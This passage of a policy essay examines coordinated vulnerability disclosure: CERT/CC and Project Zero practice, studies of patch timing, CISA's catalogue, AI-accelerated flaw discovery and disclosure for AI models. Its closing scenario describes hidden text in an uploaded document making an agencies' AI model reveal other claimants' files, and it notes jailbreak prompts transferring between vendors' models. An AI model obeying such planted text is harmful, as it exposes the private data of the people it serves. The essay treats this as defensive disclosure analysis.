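The two organisations disagree about whether to tell anyone else early. CERT/CC will share details before publication with trusted people who can contribute to a solution, and with critical infrastructure operators it thinks are at risk. Project Zero refuses such requests by default. It found that sharing under embargo led to more leaks and slower fixes, and that nobody applied consistent criteria for who was included. An agency that uses a flawed product might therefore get details early from CERT/CC, but would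 get only the bare notice from Project Zero.

### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

The best-known study of how publicity affects patching is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang. They used combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to compare how quickly software makers fixed flaws before and after the flaws became public. At any given moment, a maker that had not yet released a fix was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public.

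The raw data look less favourable. Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, used data released by Arora and his colleagues to plot how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went without a fix. It presented the curve as a challenge to the popular belief that publicity makes software makers fix flaws faster. Such a plot can mislead, because flaws published immediately may be less serious than those reported privately, and makers fix serious flaws first. The study allowed for severity, so its estimate is probably the better guide, but that estimate depends on the adjustment being right.

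It also measures the effect of publication, whereas a disclosure window is supposed to work through the threat of publication. Project Zero's figures come closer to testing the effect of the threat. Between February 2015 and July 2025, Project Zero reported 1,927 flaws under a 90-day deadline that allowed a 14-day grace period.

| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5 per cent |
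| Fixed in the grace period | 238 | 12.4 per cent |
| Published without a fix | 60 | 3.1 per cent |

For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let software makers choose when flaws were disclosed. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. Under Project Zero's disclosure deadline, one maker responded 40 per cent faster over seven years, and another doubled how often it released security updates.

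This is good evidence that makers can meet an enforced deadline, but weaker evidence that the deadline made software safer overall. Project Zero extended its deadlines only five times in 12 years, so makers had reason to believe it would enforce them. But Project Zero acknowledges that some makers put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for those other flaws. Makers' security teams also grew and improved over the same years, regardless of Project Zero.

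### Whether publication helps attackers

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) tested the main argument for delaying publication. They compared attacks on flaws published immediately with attacks on flaws first reported privately. According to their article for the LSE, they used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms.

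Immediate publication brought the first attack sooner, and the attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because attackers also gave up sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham think attackers stopped because defenders put protections in place earlier, and they warn against concluding that private reporting is always better. The alerts record attempted attacks, not successful break-ins, so the data can't show which policy did less damage.

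For a small agency, the timing of attacks probably matters more than the total number. A big bank can respond to a public warning the same afternoon, while a county benefits office with one technician might need weeks, so early attacks will catch it unprepared. The two researchers make a similar point about weaker and poorer parts of society. They also found that immediate publication accelerated attacks most when people were reporting many flaws at once.

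Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helped attackers, because anyone skilled enough to turn one of its reports into a working attack could find flaws of their own. That argument is weaker now that AI models can do much of this work.

### How the lesson reaches agencies

Publishing a flaw only helps agencies that notice the publication. The hospitals hit by WannaCry already had a fix and two alerts. The US government has since set deadlines for its agencies to fix some published flaws. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, keeps a public list called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which covers flaws that attackers are known to have used. When it started the list in 2021, it ordered civilian federal agencies to fix newly listed flaws by a set date, normally within two weeks.

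The order seems to have had some effect. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security from the outside, reported in 2024 that federal civilian agencies were 56 per cent more likely than other organisations to meet the deadlines. Anyone can read the list, but only those agencies have to meet its deadlines, so the obligation probably explains part of the difference. Better funding or closer supervision could also contribute.

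A 2020 order from CISA told civilian agencies to publish a policy for accepting reports of flaws from outsiders and to promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith. An agency may ask the finder to keep quiet only for a reasonable time. If a credible report concerns commercial software that other organisations probably use too, the agency must tell CISA immediately. Few of the rules in other fields oblige an agency to pass on a fault because others may share it. California's law on frontier AI does not, and neither did any rule that governed the Osprey's gearbox assessments.

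All of this depends on the CVE list. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only if the flaw has a CVE number, and the software agencies use to check their computers looks up flaws by the same numbers. The list nearly lost its funding in April 2025, when MITRE, which runs it under a federal contract, warned that the contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months.

A lapse would have left people without a common name for new flaws, which could have slowed agencies down almost as much as secrecy, even though no flaw would have become secret. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that lawmakers planned to put CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill, which is still unfinished.

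In August 2026, NIST asked for ideas on modernising the National Vulnerability Database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek proposed four structural changes to the wider CVE system in their response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*. They think AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing flaws.

### More flaws than makers can fix

Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. The flaws may also be worse on average. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that in the company's analysis, flaws found by AI were more likely to let an attacker remotely run code on a computer.

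AI has weakened both reasons for a long window. The first is that few other people will find the same flaw in the meantime, but Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) describes a rising rate of rediscovery. The second, which justified the extra 30 days for users, is that attackers need time to work out a flaw from its fix. Silvanovich now treats that time as roughly zero, so withholding the details mostly gives users a false sense of safety.

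Project Zero is shortening its window in stages because the makers it consulted objected to a sudden change. They warned that attackers would get details of unfixed flaws, that staff would drop more serious work to meet the deadline, and that some makers would stop trying. The last worry is the most interesting, because a deadline only puts pressure on makers who think they can meet it.

Suppose a small team fixes flaws in the order they are reported. It can fix three a week but starts receiving five. Its backlog grows by two a week, so a report that arrives after ten weeks has 20 others ahead of it and waits almost seven weeks before the team starts on it.

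| Window | When new reports start to miss the deadline |
|---|---|
| 90 days | After about 19 weeks |
| 30 days | After about 6 weeks |

Neither window solves the problem, and the shorter one fails sooner. The shorter window helps only if it pushes the team to fix more flaws each week, by hiring people or having AI write the repairs. A large company can probably do this, but two volunteers who maintain a free program in the evenings may not be able to, and governments use many such programs.

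Anthropic's record suggests that finders also hesitate to publish. By November 2026, it had reported serious flaws whose 90-day deadlines had passed without publication, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. That may well have been kind, but a maker that has seen one deadline extended will take the next one less seriously. Anthropic also offers to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports, and to supply a patch with each report where it can.

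Other companies would give more weight to the people who fix flaws. Fox (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat, argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI should not override a process that depends on people and trust. Zorz (2026) describes a plan that lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*. The government has its own coordination programme, Gold Eagle. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts said officials had oversold the programme, but that it could help organisations decide which flaws to deal with first.

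### Flaws in AI models

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a similar system for general-purpose AI models. Its definition of a flaw includes security holes and unsafe or otherwise unwanted behaviour. The paper recommends a standard form for reports, AI company programmes that accept reports and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a centre that passes each report to everyone the flaw affects.

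The disclosure system for software suits AI flaws badly in several ways. A programmer can often correct the faulty code, but a developer who retrains a model or adds a filter may only make the bad behaviour rarer. For example, a translation model might drop the word "not" in 8 out of 100 sentences before an update and 1 out of 100 after it. That would be good enough for a tourist office but not for an asylum office. A useful report therefore has to give the failure rate and explain how the finder measured it, as Longpre and colleagues recommend.

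Project Zero's new rule happens to avoid the difficulty of deciding whether a flaw counts as fixed. Its researchers used to exchange several messages with a maker to agree on this, but the answer no longer affects the disclosure date. A finder could apply the same rule to a model that will never be entirely fixed. However, on day 90 the finder might publish a working attack that nobody can stop.

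The same flaw may also affect many models. A prompt that gets around one company's safety rules often works on its competitors' models too, so the finder has to contact all the companies and rely on them to keep the flaw secret. Software has had a few similar cases. Project Zero waited 216 days instead of the usual 90 before publishing the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, which affected processors from several makers.

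When several companies' products have the same flaw, each company can still face useful pressure to fix it. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* that the time a software maker took to release a fix depended partly on how many other companies had the same flaw, including companies in different markets. An AI developer might similarly not want to be the last one with a known weakness. But this pressure only works if customers can tell that the models share the weakness, and many AI flaws have no common identifier that would show this.

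The CVE list covers security flaws in AI products and other software, but it has no obvious place for errors such as a chatbot misstating the rules on benefits. CISA's catalogue is narrower, listing only flaws with a CVE number, evidence of attacks and a clear action that users can take. Some AI flaws would meet none of these conditions.

### Five agencies and one model

Suppose five agencies use one vendor's AI model to help staff with benefit claims. On day 0, Agency A finds that hidden text in an uploaded document can make the model reveal details from other claimants' files. Agencies A to D use the model on the vendor's computers, while Agency E, a state body, runs a downloaded copy.

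In this example, the vendor can't remove the weakness, but it can write a filter that blocks most attempts to exploit it. The vendor finishes the filter by day 40 if it has a 45-day deadline, and by day 80 if it has none. The finder also announces early that a flaw exists, as Project Zero does.

| Day | Agency | What it knows without a window | What it knows with a 45-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
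| 7 | A | The whole flaw | The whole flaw |
| 7 | B, C, D and E | Nothing | Someone has reported a flaw in this model, and the details are due on day 45 |
| 45 | A | The whole flaw, and that there is still no filter | The whole flaw, and that the filter stops most attempts |
| 45 | B, C and D | Nothing | The same as A, and how to test for the flaw |
| 45 | E | Nothing | The same, and that it has to install the filter itself |
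| 90 | A | The filter has arrived | Which attempts still get through, from the other agencies' tests |
| 90 | B, C and D | Nothing, unless the vendor mentions the filter | Whether anyone used the flaw on their claimants, if they kept records |
| 90 | E | An update is available that looks routine | The same as B, C and D, if it has acted |

By day 90 the filter protects B, C and D in both versions, even if the vendor has told them nothing. But the filter won't show whether somebody took claimants' details on day 20. Without a disclosure window, those agencies have no reason to check, so nobody there will search the old conversations. Agency E is worse off, since it may wait months to install an update that looks routine.

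The window still leaves four agencies exposed for 45 days while Agency A knows what is wrong, and a 90-day window would double that time. Agency A could do much better by phoning the other four on day 1 and advising them to stop letting the model open documents from claimants. It wouldn't need to explain how the hidden text works.

Project Zero's objections to early sharing are weaker here. A warning to 4,000 organisations would probably leak, but one to four agencies is unlikely to, and it wouldn't slow the vendor down. The harder problem for A is knowing who the other four are. If A were a civilian federal agency and an outside researcher had reported the flaw to it, the 2020 order would require A to tell CISA, which could look for the other four. The order is less clear about flaws that A's own staff find.

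A disclosure window makes sense in this example because an attacker could exploit the flaw. If the model had instead been quoting an out-of-date manual, the news would be of little use to an attacker, but the other agencies would need it just as much. Agency A would then have no good reason to wait 45 days, or even until it had finished its own investigation, before warning them.
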